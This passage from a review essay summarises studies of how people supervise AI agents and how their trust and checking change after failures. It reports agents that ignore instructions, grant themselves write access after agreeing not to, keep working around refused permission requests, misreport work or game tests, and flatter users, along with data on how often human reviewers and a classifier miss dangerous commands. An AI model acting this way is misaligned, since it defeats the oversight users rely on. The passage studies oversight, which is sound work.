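Participants didn't trust the assistant more after it caught the error either. Similarly, if a company adds an automated check after a failure, its engineers may not trust the check more after seeing it work. The evidence for this is weak, because the assistant was always right and participants saw it work only once. With 109 people in the AI versions, the study had about a 73% chance of detecting a medium-sized interaction between the error and the type of AI help, so it could easily have missed a small one. Each person took part in a single session of about 17 minutes, so the study also doesn't show whether trust recovers over time.

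Both experiments concern separate components, whereas the hypothetical team has one agent that does several jobs through one interface. Similarly, Feng considers it an open question whether a driver's experience of one capability in a car, such as route advice, leads to accurate or mistaken expectations of another, such as steering. A single conversational interface could make the boundaries between capabilities harder to see.

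### Beliefs that do not move

Trust can fall on average even though many people don't react to a given failure at all. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each completed 30 trials with AI help, ten on grammar, ten on travel planning and ten on questions about images. On every trial they saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was right. They then estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right in future.

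In 67.3% of trials the estimate did not change. In 76.4% it changed by less than five points.

The researchers compared people's estimates with those of a version of the Beta model. Starting from an estimate of 80% with the weight of ten observations, the model's estimate falls to about 73% after one wrong answer or rises to about 82% after one right answer. On average, people's estimates moved about half as far as the model's, but in trials where people changed their estimates at all, they moved about 95% as far.

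The higher figure comes from trials selected because the estimate moved, so it doesn't show that people update almost perfectly once they decide to update. Biswas and colleagues also warn that an unchanged estimate doesn't prove an unchanged belief, since someone whose confidence rose by two points might not bother to move the slider. That explanation is less convincing after a failure, when, under the model, the change should be larger.

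People who expected the AI to be right changed their estimates of its accuracy more often after failures than after successes. The odds of a change rose with the gap between what a person expected and what happened. For someone who had put the AI's accuracy at 80%, the odds in the fitted model were about 2.2 times as high after a wrong answer as after a right one. When people changed their estimates, the new estimates were about 19 points lower after a wrong answer than after a right one, other things being equal.

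This affects how to read any experiment that reports an average fall in trust. If trust in a team of five engineers falls by 10 points on average, each engineer may have lost 10 points, or one may have lost 50 and the other four lost none. The two teams would need different responses. In the reanalysis, participants who never changed their estimates saw feedback just as surprising as the others did. Their estimates were about 30 points away from the AI's real accuracy at both the start and the end of a task, while the others narrowed the gap from 31 points to 21.

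People may also change their beliefs about an AI without changing their behaviour. Biswas and colleagues list this as a separate calibration failure, in which a person lowers their estimate of the AI's accuracy but relies on it as much as before. They didn't test whether this happened. They report only that people changed their estimates about as often on trials where they had delegated to the AI (30%) as on trials where they had not (33%), which doesn't show what people did next.

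### Reviewing code after a visible failure

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) directly measured how people checked a coding agent's work. They gave six short Python tasks to 36 people, most of whom described their skill as intermediate. In each task, the agent wrote one function straight into the file, such as one that added up a member's charges and refunds. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to run automated checks and could move on only once the code passed. The instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

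The six tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round the agent wrote one correct program, one with an obvious defect that failed the checks, and one with a hidden defect that passed them. In the billing task, for example, the hidden defect made the program ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The order of the three types varied between participants, but each participant saw the same order in both rounds.

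Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had a result. They were usually confident about the ones they missed: in 34 of those 43 tasks they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. The results differed according to when the hidden defect appeared:

| Position of the hidden defect | Tasks | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the visible failure in its round | 36 | 39% |
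| After the visible failure in its round | 35 | 40% |
| Directly after the visible failure | 24 | 50% |
| After it, with one correct task between | 11 | 9% |
| First round | 36 | 28% |
| Second round | 35 | 51% |

Seeing the agent fail made no difference overall (39% versus 40%). This evidence is weaker than it looks because the comparison is based on the order of events within each round. By the second round, everyone had already seen a visible failure, including the people whose hidden defect came earlier in that round than the visible failure. The comparison therefore can't show how people would have checked if the agent had never failed.

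The more striking difference is that engineers fixed 12 of 24 defects directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a single correct task came between. Dissanayake and colleagues interpret this as a brief return of careful checking that one success may be enough to end. If they are right, engineers in real work would relax long before they learned whether the fault was gone, because an agent that succeeds at nearly everything will succeed again within minutes.

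But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and the difference was narrowly significant in the researchers' main test (p = 0.046). A simpler test that treated every task as independent gave p = 0.023, but one more fixed defect among the 11 would raise that to about 0.14. An error of that size is possible because the reported figures differ by one fixed defect. The two groups contain 13 fixed defects out of 35, or 37%, while the reported 40% requires 14.

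The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 75% of billing tasks but in only 8% of the tasks that involved merging overlapping class times, so an unlucky mix of tasks could make six people look careless. The researchers adjusted for each task's average and still found a difference, but the averages are uncertain because there were so few cases. The timing of the defect might also explain the difference. For the six people in the smaller group, the defect always came last in the round, when they may have been tired or in a hurry, whereas for half of the comparison group it came second. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive and ask for larger studies that vary the timing independently.

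The evidence for improvement between rounds comes from more people. After the first round, participants saw the results for their first three solutions, including any defects they had let through. They then fixed 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%, and the improvement remained significant after the researchers accounted for differences between tasks. Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in about 92% of hidden-defect tasks in both rounds, but the share in which they produced evidence of the defect rose from 42% to 57%, and the share in which they recognised it rose from 31% to 54%.

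No comparison group did the second round without seeing results from the first, so practice might explain some or all of this. By the second round, participants knew the interface and the kinds of mistake the agent made. They had also learned something about the experiment. P42 said that failing a task that had seemed to go well suggested "there might be a trap". That was a sensible conclusion when a third of the agent's programs contained hidden defects, but an engineer whose agent gets one database action in 500 wrong has much less reason to keep looking for errors.

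Still, the results could plausibly have helped more than the visible failures did. Reviewers who see an automated check catch a defect may take it as reassurance that the checks work, but they can't interpret a list of defects they personally approved that way. If this feedback caused the improvement, teams that plant known errors in the approval stream should also tell each reviewer which ones they missed.

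Participants' confidence on hidden-defect tasks barely changed, averaging 4.17 out of five in the first round and 4.09 in the second, although detection nearly doubled. Skill with Python was a better indicator of performance. Beginners fixed 17% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### AI models that check a teammate

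AI models increasingly check one another's work. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) used a game to measure how much they check after a failure. The results are evidence only about models, but the design solves a problem that also affects research on people. A cautious person checks a lot even when nothing has gone wrong, so heavy checking after a failure may not be a response to the failure.

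Four agents must assemble a four-part password, and each knows the answer to only one part. An agent can spend one of its four coins to check another part itself. It can also volunteer a complete password. If the password is right, every surviving agent escapes and keeps its remaining coins. If it is wrong, the volunteer dies. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three agents ran on the model under test. The fourth, D, followed a script that determined when its answer was wrong.

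To separate trust from ordinary caution, Chen compared each model with a version of itself that carried no memory between games. The memoryless version had the same instructions and could reason within a game, but it had no access to D's record from earlier games. If the version with memory checks less than the memoryless version after a run of good games, the difference reflects what it has learned about its teammates. Chen calls this reduction "trust" and makes no claim about what goes on inside the model.

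| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks, D always right | Checks, one early failure | Share aimed at D, no memory | Share aimed at D, one early failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14% | 20% |
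| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 26% | 22% |

When D was reliable, the four larger models cut their checking by 58% to 85%. The column for one early failure covers ten games in which D was right, following a first game in which it was wrong. In those ten games, Opus regained about 78% of its reduction in checking and GPT-5.1 about 68%. Gemini 3.1 Pro regained none and checked about as often as its memoryless version.

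Chen concludes that after one early failure, checking settles well above its level with a reliable teammate. Chen's figures for Sonnet do not fit this conclusion. Sonnet made 2.19 checks per game in the games after its teammate, D, failed once at the start, and 2.20 when D never failed. Checking did increase when D was right for three games and then wrong for two, rising to 2.87 per game for Sonnet and 2.51 for Opus.

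Chen also found that after D failed, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed a much larger share of their checks at D, while Opus and Sonnet spread theirs over the whole team. This resembles the choice between a targeted gate and a blanket one. The agents had some reason to check everyone, because the game never announced that D had been wrong. They had to infer it from conflicting answers or a volunteer's death, and a failed password didn't show which of its four parts was wrong.

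The division is not entirely clean, because a model's share of checks aimed at D can mislead when its total number of checks changes. After the failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28% of its checks at D, only slightly more than the 25% expected from an even spread. It counts as targeting D because it had hardly checked D before. Multiplying the shares by the totals gives a rough count of the extra checks each model made compared with its games beside a reliable D. GPT-5.1 added about 0.5 checks of D per game and 0.3 of the others, which fits the description of targeting D. Gemini 3.1 Pro added about 0.8 checks of D and 1.4 of the other teammates, which had not failed.

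Two failures in a row generally led the models to aim a larger share of their checks at D than two failures further apart did. When D was wrong in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D, compared with 24% when D was wrong in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks per game barely differed, at 2.13 and 2.11 for Sonnet and 2.23 and 2.27 for Opus, so clustering changed whom these models checked. However, when the two failures came in games 4 and 5, after three good games, Opus aimed only 27% of its checks at D, less than with the separated failures.

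Under the simple Beta model, the timing of two failures doesn't affect the final estimate. Chen suggests that the models carry their memory as a short narrative, in which two adjacent failures become "D is unreliable" but two scattered ones do not. But adjacent failures can also be real evidence of a fault that persists for a while, so an agent that responds more strongly to them isn't necessarily making an error. All these comparisons are highly uncertain because they rest on ten runs for each pattern of failures and five runs with a reliable D.

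Gemini 2.5 Flash checked more than any other model in this game, hardly reduced its checking for a reliable teammate, and earned the lowest score under every pattern of failures. Rounds in which nobody volunteered accounted for 99% of the deaths among its agents. GPT-5.1 checked least and earned the highest score under every pattern. These rankings depend on Chen's rules, under which every check costs a coin and delay leads to death. Gemini 2.5 Flash might have come first in a game with cheap checks and no penalty for waiting.

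## What users of agents say they change after a failure

Researchers have also asked people about the habits they form over months of working with an agent. In the most detailed of these studies, Mittal and colleagues used Reddit posts to list the ways agents fail the people who delegate to them, then asked 73 experienced users what they had changed, or would change, after such failures.

### The failures people report

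The researchers collected 163,487 posts from between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about coding agents, other agents and language models. They used a language model to search the posts for cases where an agent carried out a task in a way its user had not expected. It found 4,367 posts describing 6,623 such failures, which fall into 23 categories. On a test sample that two researchers had labelled by hand, the model was right about 95% of the time when it reported a failure, but it found only about two thirds of the failures in the sample.

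Many of these failures are milder than a deleted table, such as an agent flattering its user. The most common complaint was an agent that ran all night without making progress (15.4% of the failures), followed by agents that ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%) and agents that departed from the expected plan (11.5%). Only 4.2% involved an agent that took a serious step without asking.

In the survey, each participant read about five of the categories, each with a short scenario. For each one, they said whether they had experienced the failure and rated how serious it was, how easy it was to notice and how willing they would be to delegate again. They also described what they would do immediately and in the longer term. Of the 365 ratings, 187 came from people who had experienced the failure, 114 from people who had not but found it plausible, and 64 from people who found it implausible.

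| Failure | Share of failures on Reddit | Raters who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Excessive flattery or apology | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Running on without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Bypassing a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |

Across all 23 categories, how often Reddit users complained about a failure did not correlate with how many survey participants had experienced it. The posts are useful for identifying possible failures, but not for estimating how common they are.

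### Instructions, permissions and checks

Changing the agent's instructions was the most common longer-term response, at 36% of the changes people described. When an agent had overstepped its authority, people tended to change its permissions. When it had misreported its work or gamed a test, they tended to check its output by hand. Both choices make sense because permissions limit what an agent can do but don't make its reports more accurate.

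After an agent turned a task into a needlessly elaborate change, one participant, P053, left the change out of the project and told the agent not to write code until the two of them had agreed on the scope. P053 also limited time and repeated attempts, and required the agent to get approval before enlarging a task. The approval rule is a targeted gate, but if P053 only wrote it into the instructions, it works only when the agent stops to ask.

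Changing an agent's instructions may be popular because it is quick, but ignored instructions were also the second most common complaint on Reddit. In one of the survey's scenarios, which a language model wrote from real posts, a user tells an agent to work only in the folder for a payments service. The agent strays, the user reminds it, and a few minutes later it edits another file outside the folder. Instructions can also fail when the agent tries to follow them. The hypothetical company's agent could try to obey "never touch the live database" and still delete the orders table because it mistook the live database for the test copy. Taking away the agent's password for the live database would prevent the deletion whether the agent ignored the instruction or confused the databases.

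Developers often put such lessons into files that the agent reads or settings that constrain it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, in July and August 2025. The developers based their advance setup on failures they had imagined or already met. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another constantly revised a file of standing instructions. A third had learned not to leave an agent alone on a long project, because it would contradict its own technical decisions hours later. This developer now wrote detailed specifications before the agent produced any code. But some developers had never changed the default settings.

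Permissions also have gaps. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others about agents' permission requests. One interviewee, P12, refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and P12 couldn't tell whether its new approach complied with the refusals. Another, P06, gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, but it changed others too. Narrower access would have solved P06's problem, but P12 needed a way to rule out an entire approach instead of refusing one request at a time.

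Checking by hand works even if the agent doesn't follow instructions, but it takes time on every task, so people look for shortcuts. The developers in the Microsoft interviews read the agent's plan instead of its code, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output, or trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. Someone who reports checking more after a failure could mean any of these. Anyone who relied on passing tests would have missed every hidden defect in the coding experiment described earlier.

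People who had only imagined a failure proposed permission changes more often than people who had experienced one, who tended to propose new instructions and manual checks. Mittal and colleagues see the experienced users as more pragmatic. That may be right, since people who have worked with a tightly restricted agent know how much useful work the restrictions hold up. But the comparison pools different kinds of failure. Few participants had experienced security bypasses or leaks of private information, which are obvious reasons to tighten permissions. Most had experienced flattery, which no permission setting can prevent. The difference could therefore appear even if experience had no effect on anyone's preferences. Comparing people who rated the same failure would be a better test, but only 14 to 17 people rated each one.

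### Why experience went with less concern

People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less serious, on a five-point scale, than people who found it plausible but had not experienced it. They were also 0.9 points more willing to delegate again. These figures account for differences between participants and between categories of failure, so the result isn't only due to common failures, such as flattery, being mild.

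The survey compares different people at one time, so this result need not contradict the experiments in which trust fell after a failure. A user's willingness to delegate might fall from five to four after a failure and still be higher than that of someone who has only read about it.

Mittal and colleagues point to research showing that people give more weight to a risk they have read about than to the same risk learned from experience. A scenario describes only the failure, while a user who has experienced a failure may also remember hundreds of tasks that went well. If so, the less worried group could be judging the risk more accurately.

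Knowing a remedy may also make a failure seem less serious. P034, the participant who redid an agent's fix by hand, knew exactly how to get back to a working version. But the researchers note that P034's and P053's severity ratings don't reflect the work each lost. A manager who relied on such ratings would underestimate how much work the team loses to failures.

The two groups may also have had different events in mind. "Acting outside the task" covers both an unwanted edit to a help file and a change to another team's configuration, and people who reported it may mostly have experienced the milder kind. Participants could also report only the failures they had noticed, and they expected the most serious kinds to be the hardest to notice, so some who reported no security bypass may have had one without knowing.

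People who have had a failure may also rate it as less serious, on average, than people who haven't because some of those who found it most serious quit using agents and weren't surveyed. The researchers deliberately recruited frequent users, who rated their own use of agents at 4.7 out of five on average. Suppose 100 people go through the same failure. Twenty rate it five for seriousness and give up on agents, while 80 rate it two and carry on. The average is 2.6, but a survey of current users reaches only the 80, whose average is 2.0. If people who have never had the failure correctly guess 2.6, the survey will show a gap of 0.6 points, as large as the one the researchers found, although nobody's opinion has changed. This explanation is less plausible for flattery, which few people would quit over, than for a lost database.

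The survey can't separate these explanations. If known remedies explain the result, practising a restore from backup might help the engineers regain confidence after the deletion. But if the most alarmed users have left, the ratings are a poor guide to how an alarmed engineer will react.

Raters were least willing to delegate again after an agent bypassed a security control. Their willingness averaged 2.1 out of five, about 0.9 points lower than for the other failures. In one scenario, a user tells the agent that a directory is read-only and asks it only to propose a change. The agent agrees, then gives itself write access. Only 5 of the 17 raters had experienced such a bypass, compared with about half for the other failures. People who hadn't experienced a failure were generally less willing to delegate, which accounts for roughly 0.2 of the 0.9 points. Much of the rest may be due to the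 type of failure, since tighter permissions offer little reassurance when the agent has just bypassed a restriction.

### Differences between developers

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 107 people answered questions about permissions. Of these, 31.8% said they paid less attention once an agent had worked reliably several times, and 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. A fifth approved requests by default, but 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

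Successful work therefore seems to make users less attentive, at least a third of them, but the survey can't show whether a failure makes them more attentive again. Salerno and colleagues drafted a question about unexpected behaviour but dropped it because the multiple-choice answers were too restrictive. They also warn that repeated approval may come from fatigue or a deadline rather than growing trust. If the hypothetical team's engineers approve every database command for a month, that alone is a poor reason to remove the approval requirement.

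Developers also differ widely in how much autonomy they give agents to begin with. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, recruited through social media, referrals and the paid research platform Prolific. Participants rated how independently their agents worked on 11 kinds of task, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, compared with only 2.1% for differences between kinds of task. Developers told to "be more careful with the agent" would therefore probably restrict it in quite different ways.

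Individual developers give an agent different levels of autonomy for different tasks. The remaining 70% of the variation includes measurement error, but also these personal patterns, which cancel out in the averages. For example, one engineer may leave testing to the agent and plan closely with it, while a colleague does the reverse.

The same survey contains some evidence that people want check-ins aimed at the kinds of trouble they have had. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked for, 59% wanted it to check with them before departing from the plan, compared with 34% of the others. For agents that used too much time or money, the figures were 63% and 20%. Wu and colleagues tested 70 pairings of a reason for stepping in with a preferred check-in and found an association in 14. None of the 14 involved risky commands, possibly because many developers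 want to approve those whether or not they have had trouble. The associations don't show whether stepping in or the preference came first. A developer who cares a lot about scope might both step in sooner and want more check-ins.

Hearing about other people's failures was not enough to make developers careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could otherwise have explained it because heavy users may both hear more news and approve more requests. However, P12, the interviewee whose agent worked around refusals, had become more cautious after reading "horror stories".

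Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without a close look. Those who read the line-by-line changes were more careful about approving certain actions, including destructive commands, so P034's new habit may come with more caution about actions too. But a command can delete customer orders without changing any code, so an engineer who responded to the deletion only by reading code more closely could miss the next one.

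### Regret about a successful action

Someone can want more control over an agent even when its work was good. *Assistant or Actor?* calls this "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent acted without the person's authorisation, not that it made an error. Twenty computer science students used an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, always in the same order. In the second task it wrote and sent an email to a professor without showing it to them first. They rated their trust in the agent and their wish for it to ask before acting on scales from one to five:

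| Task, in order | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students rated the email task 3.7 out of five for success, and most thought the text was adequate or good, but all 20 objected that the agent had sent the email without a preview. One, P18, had told it to send the email and still expected it to stop first. The agent may therefore have followed its instructions, with the students realizing only afterwards that they wanted to approve the email before it was sent. They reacted more strongly to this than to the assignment check, which had higher stakes but left the final decision to them.

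Average trust fell by 0.8 points on the email task and returned to its earlier level on the next one, so the students' objection evidently didn't spread to everything the agent did. That favours adding a check only before the agent sends messages, which would have let the students keep getting quick answers about their files. But the later tasks asked mainly for advice, and the email went to a test account. Nobody asked the students to let the agent send a second email, so the study can't show whether they came to trust the agent with email again. Because everyone did the tasks in the same order, practice or novelty could also have affected the ratings.

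Control over consequences also matters when people consider giving an agent more freedom. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to do so and analysed 175 answers. Two thirds mentioned reliability, but 59% asked for at least one of three other things: limits on what the agent could do, a clear view of what it was doing, or a way to undo its mistakes. The hypothetical team's engineers might therefore want limited database access and a tested way to restore the table, as well as a record without further failures.

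### What memory and imagination miss

People remember only some of the failures they have experienced. When Mittal and colleagues asked participants for an example of a failure before showing them any scenarios, the answers covered 14 of the 23 categories of failure. Nobody mentioned flattery, although 13 of the 16 people who later rated it said they had experienced it. How often participants recalled a kind of failure unprompted did not correlate with how many recognised it from a description. An interviewer who asks only about "the last time the agent failed" will therefore miss some kinds of failure and the changes that followed them.

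People's descriptions of their current behaviour are also uncertain. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully. Records of an agent's actions could help people check their memories, but only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited those actions.

Answers about imagined failures also leave out the effort of keeping up the remedy. Someone can promise to approve every deletion without picturing the fortieth request on a busy afternoon. Even a person who has adopted a new habit can't say in a single survey how long it will last. The survey had no follow-up, so we don't know whether P034 was still reading every change three months later. If P034 is like the one-third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents who paid less attention after an agent worked reliably,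 the habit will weaken as the agent succeeds.

To measure how long a restriction lasts, researchers would need to follow the same people from before a failure until well after it, recording their settings and how much of the agent's work they read. They would also need to follow similar users whose agents had not failed, because people tend to loosen their supervision with experience. Without that comparison, a user who returned to the old settings after six months would seem to have recovered fully, even if the comparison users had by then granted their agents much more autonomy.

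## What review of every action catches and costs

Companies that make agents could run such a follow-up study, because their products can record approvals, interruptions and changes of settings. So far, they have published work on how people supervise agents in general, which is useful for judging the effects of requiring approval for every action but helps little with understanding recovery after a failure.

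### How supervision changes with experience

Experienced users of Claude Code turn on full auto-approve more often than newcomers, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how they oversee the agent. That is plausible, since people who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less.

Anthropic also had its model, Claude, sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. Many were real supervision. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

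But the interruption rate can rise without any extra checking. Users who turn on auto-approve get no prompts to refuse, so they object by interrupting the agent instead. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Anthropic reports the trends in interruption and auto-approve separately, so the people who interrupt may not be the people who auto-approve. The rise in auto-approve is also partly due to the product, which at the time started new users on manual approval.

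Reviewing every action is hardest to keep up on long jobs. Among agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Claude made these estimates, and it tended to overstate human involvement.

Anthropic didn't link any of these figures to failures. A user with 750 sessions has probably seen the agent fail several times, but different users see failures at different points. Even if every user went back to manual approval for a week after a bad failure, only a few would be doing so in any given week, and the average would still rise smoothly. Anthropic can link one user's Claude Code sessions, so it could probably check whether this happens, but no company appears to have published such an analysis.

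### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement of auto mode as the default gives a figure of 97%, which the company takes as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

Users may well be approving requests without checking them carefully, but a high approval rate can't prove it, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose four requests in 1,000 are faulty. A perfect reviewer approves 99.6% of requests, a reviewer who catches 30% of the faults approves 99.9%, and one who reads nothing approves 100%. Users who approve 97% refuse 30 requests in 1,000, so at that fault rate most of the actions they refuse are harmless.

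Users are less likely to agree when the agent presents a whole plan; they reject 39% of plans, according to the August announcement. But a plan gives a user more to disagree with, and many rejections may only mean that the user preferred another approach.

An agent can influence even experts' judgement calls. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The analysts chose the agent's preferred option, which researchers had assigned at random, 86% of the time. Such choices often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent needn't have been a mistake. But a reviewer who tends to adopt the agent's preference is a weak check on a subtly wrong plan.

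Records of code review have the same problem as approval rates. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes that coding agents proposed to public software projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains both changes, since reviewers whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more but inspect just as closely.

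That argument relies on comments as a measure of inspection, but reviewers mostly comment when they find something to say. Better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the code's quality directly. They found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which is some evidence against a general improvement in agents. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects also fell between January and June 2025, so reviewers probably hadn't become more lenient about everything, but the agents may still have improved.

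Review also causes delays, which approval rates don't measure. In the same records, the median time between a proposed change and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, probably because changes spent longer in a queue. Such delays can greatly slow an agent that needs approval for every step.

### Tests with a planted danger

Researchers can measure attention directly by planting a fault and seeing whether the reviewer stops it. In Anthropic's test, paid testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that decline might be because the testers who got through 50 prompts were also the hastiest.

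The 13.6% figure is an uncertain guide to how an engineer would treat a live database just after losing one. Knowing they were being evaluated probably made the testers more careful, but working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk probably had the opposite effect.

Anthropic ran the same commands through the auto mode classifier, which blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%). The testers refused 143, only six of which the classifier had let through. If the testers had reviewed every command the classifier passed and behaved as they did in the test, the two together would have stopped 943, an increase of less than one percentage point over the classifier alone.

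The classifier did somewhat worse on real cases. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic collected 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The sample also includes only actions that somebody refused or later flagged, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. It blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions by mistake.

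Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the test because users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either mode led to harm overall.

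Reading prompts more carefully would not prevent every harmful approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files, and failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent acted without asking, for instance because the user had switched on a mode that allows everything. In 31, with some overlap, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command. These reports can't show how many other incidents prompts prevented, but even a careful engineer could have approved some of these commands.

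Reviewing routine requests can also leave a person with too little attention for a dangerous one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares a guard that sends five actions to a person for review with one that sends hundreds. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second guard's reviewer is likely to click "approve" without reading, even though most people would call that guard safer. Anthropic's finding about long sessions fits this account.

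A team can reduce the number of approval requests by running the agent in a sandbox, where it can do only limited damage and its actions need no approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, and adds that sandboxing works only if someone has configured it correctly. The hypothetical company's agent would have been harmless in a sandbox with no connection to the live database, but somebody had evidently given it that connection.

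### Rules written in advance

If approving every action is tiring, people could decide in advance what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions during a day of email, travel and errands. The user's requests called for 11 of the actions, and the other seven went beyond those requests, for instance by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions.

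One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model had decided beforehand which actions could run and which needed the user's approval. The third group set four standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
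|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overstepping actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overstepping actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The standing rules did worst mainly because most of them still left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overstepping actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 themselves, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked nothing the user needed, 23 of 35 people chose "ask".

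It's unclear why this group approved more of what it saw. People who felt strongly could write "never" and avoid the prompt, which would leave the more willing people to answer it. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the group also blocked fewer overstepping actions in total.

The automated reviewer sent all seven overstepping actions to the user, along with three that the user's requests called for. A check that asks the user can't stop an action the user approves, and participants approved almost half of the overstepping actions. If the system had refused all ten actions instead of asking, it would have blocked every overstepping action but also the three useful ones.

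People asked to approve each action did best, but they still let through about 40% of the overstepping actions. Some of these approvals were hardly mistakes. One of the seven overstepping actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would want and 30 of the 34 people in the group approved. Excluding that call, the group let through 32%. They reviewed only 18 requests, written in plain language, so someone reviewing 200 technical commands a day is unlikely to do better.

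The lead of 5.7 percentage points over automated review may also be due to chance, since Yan's estimates of the other differences had margins of about 12 points either way. Only the difference between standing rules and approval of each action was reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added participants to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, but the original sample showed a similar pattern. Sessions took about 11 minutes and put no real money or messages at stake, so the experiment doesn't test fatigue or what people would do after a month with their rules.

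The experiment suggests that vague targeted gates would be risky for the hypothetical company. A rule to "ask about anything involving the database" leaves every decision to whoever is on duty, unlike a rule that the agent may never delete a table on the live system, which requires no decision from them.

### Outside approval of software changes

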